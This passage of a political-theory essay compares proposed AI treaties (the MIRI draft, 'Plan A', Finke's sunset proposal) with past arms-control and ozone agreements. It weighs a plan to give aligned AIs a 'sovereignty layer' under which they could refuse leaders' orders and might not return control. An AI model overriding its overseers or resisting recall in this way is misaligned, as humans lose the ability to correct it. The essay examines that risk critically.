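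The reply is reasonable if the comparison is with a race in which nobody can see what anyone else is doing. But another point in the critique is harder to answer. Mutual nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. With an AI project, the warning would be more like a panel of experts who often disagree concluding that the project might have become dangerous. Each power would have to decide whether to wreck both economies based on evidence that the other could sincerely dispute.

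It is also unclear who could commit either country to the deal. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president cannot do this alone, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. These obstacles would slow the deal, but they would also give Americans some say in it, while Chinese citizens would have no comparable check.

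Up to this point, Plan A looks more like a truce than a founding. It creates no legislature or court, and the two powers remain rivals. Either can withdraw, though it would face terrible consequences.

### Handing over the "sovereignty layer"

The founding comes at the end, around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned. People then hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the policy layer for themselves. The American president and China's leader would still make everyday decisions. But an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles, and it would refuse to go along if either leader tried to launch them for no reason or if someone attempted a coup. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers would come from badly behaved humans, so humans should not have the last word on those matters.

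This is close to Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as the one who decides in an emergency. Calling it a layer understates its authority, because a president who needs an AI's approval to command the army is subordinate to that AI.

Until the handover, humans would control the AIs and could still change course. The handover would be much harder to reverse. An AI that can refuse a president's order to launch the missiles must also be able to refuse an order to give them back. Otherwise, a president planning a coup would first order their return. A recall could require, for example, large majorities in the legislatures of several countries, but the AI would have to judge whether the votes were free, and it would still hold the weapons while deciding.

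The schedule is also very short. The scenario's researchers make alignment a science in 2038, begin to trust the AIs in 2039 and hand over to them in 2040. An expert might follow that, but most people could hardly understand such a change in two years, let alone agree to it.

*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that political theory has little to offer here because theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have broadly similar minds. The paper sets six conditions for giving an artificial agent authority over people: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the agent, freedom from domination, leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them, and institutions that do not decay. Failing any one is enough to reject a proposal, and the paper concludes that a superintelligence with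 limited powers fails four.

Better institutions might repair two of those failures, but Rost thinks the other two need new theory. One is that citizens may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, while the philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the case for its basic rules. The other is domination. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that someone is kind and never does. The paper also draws on David Estlund's remark that knowing better does not make anyone the boss. Joseph Raz's view is more favorable to the AI's authority, because he thinks an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But people must be able to check the authority's record, which is difficult when an AI understands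 them far better than they understand it.

These objections apply only partly in 2040, when the AIs taking over would be about as capable as the best humans. They apply fully once superintelligence arrives, which in the scenario happens almost immediately afterwards.

Defenders of the handover can answer the objection about domination better than the one about reasons. Kenyans have no control over the American, Russian and Chinese missiles that could strike them, so by Pettit's standard the great powers already dominate them. An AI that could only refuse to launch might dominate them less than the people who can launch today. This supports the narrowest version of the plan, but the argument weakens with each further power the AI acquires. An AI that must detect and stop coups, for example, would need to watch a great many people.

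### Leaving, changing and ending the deal

The three plans differ most in what a dissatisfied country could do.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent starts it | All the great powers | The United States and China, then others who join | The United States and China |
| Pressure on outsiders | Punishment, in a system meant to include everyone | Loss of AI chips, sanctions, then force | Mainly control of the chip supply |
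| Leaving | Baruch named no right to leave | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips, with force still possible | Either power could break the deal and risk its own computers |
| Changing the rules | Left to later negotiation | The Executive Council, by consensus | Bargaining, then partly the AIs |
| Ending | No date | No date | Handover around 2040 |

Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would spend its last year handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Their reasoning is sound if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. But a state that left would lose its benefits and its voice in the agreement while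 remaining bound by the ban on building superintelligence.

Finke examined how eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment end, including the nuclear and biological weapons treaties and the Paris climate agreement. None lists conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their terms on ending mostly cover members that want to leave early. An AI treaty needs conditions for lapsing more than most treaties do, because its members would give up large benefits while it lasted.

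Finke recommends that the treaty end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval, and the members would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

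Under Finke's rule the ban lapses unless members agree to keep it, whereas in the MIRI draft it continues until both powers agree to relax it. The MIRI draft therefore lets whichever power is more cautious, or benefits more from the ban, keep it in place. By the tests from Weimar, Finke's version looks much more like a suspension, since it has an end date that no single state can postpone. It is also more dangerous, because a quarrel over unrelated matters in the fifth year could restart the race.

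Someone who thinks extinction is likely will prefer the MIRI rule, and someone more afraid of a permanent directorate will prefer Finke's. A compromise, which neither text proposes, would let the ban continue after five years only if a much wider group of states voted for it.

### Binding people who never signed

Defenders of both AI agreements can argue that treaties have always bound some people by force. The UN Charter requires the organisation to make non-members follow its principles as far as is necessary for peace. The victors of 1945 wrote the Charter without Germany or Japan.

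The fight against the slave trade is a better example, because hardly anyone now regrets it. Brazil had promised Britain in a treaty to end the trade but let it flourish. In 1850 British warships plainly violated Brazil's sovereignty by entering its harbours and seizing slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban within months. If force was justified to save hundreds of thousands of people from slavery, it seems odd to say it could never be justified to save everyone from death.

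That defence works as a justification but gives less support to a claim of authority. Brazil ended the trade through its own law, which its own courts enforced, so the British did not become Brazil's legislators on the subject. By contrast, the Council in the MIRI draft would write the rule for everyone and continue to revise it.

The obvious objection to both AI agreements is that two states do not represent all of humanity. Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of the world's people, and most of them cannot vote their government out. The theorists of mixed constituent power would want support from people both as members of their states and as human beings, and neither agreement has much of either. Finke assumes that all of NATO and China would sign. This broader group would be an improvement, but it would still leave out India, Brazil, Indonesia and every country in Africa.

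The objection does not show that the two powers would be a single world sovereign. They would be equals under a contract, and each could check the other, a protection nobody would have against a lone developer. But whenever they agreed, they would act as one towards everyone else on this subject. If they refused the Kenyan government's request for more computing power, it could appeal only to those same two states.

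### Pivotal processes

Critch calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions act separately and no single step is decisive. One company might delay a training run, a parliament might require licences, chip makers might start recording where their products go, and two governments might warn each other before large runs. Everyone would use authority they already had, and courts or voters could undo one step without undoing the rest.

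The MIRI draft's appendix sketches a similar, gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration and shared information, moves on to confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only in the third stage. A country that disliked the direction could stop early on without facing Protective Actions.

Many small steps can still add up to an order that nobody chose as a whole. Critics say this of the European Union, which its member governments built treaty by treaty. If the process ended in a worldwide ban, somebody would have to deal with the last country that refused.

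The protection of the ozone layer shows how far a process can get. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974. States signed a convention in 1985 that committed them mostly to research, and binding cuts followed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Finke counts 198 parties. The protocol pressured outsiders by restricting trade with them in the harmful chemicals. But its members can tighten many of the cuts for everyone by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing countries and the rest. Kenya therefore has a vote that two powerful states cannot simply ignore, which neither AI agreement offers.

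The first binding cuts also came thirteen years after the first warning, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, a process that slow would finish far too late. Finke proposes keeping the two-stage design of the ozone agreements, but setting the limits in the first stage and working out the conditions for lifting them in the second. A few states could then act quickly, under a mandate that expired before they got used to it, while a wider group decided what should follow. For those five years, the few states would still be deciding for everyone, and the wider group would have to be ready on time.
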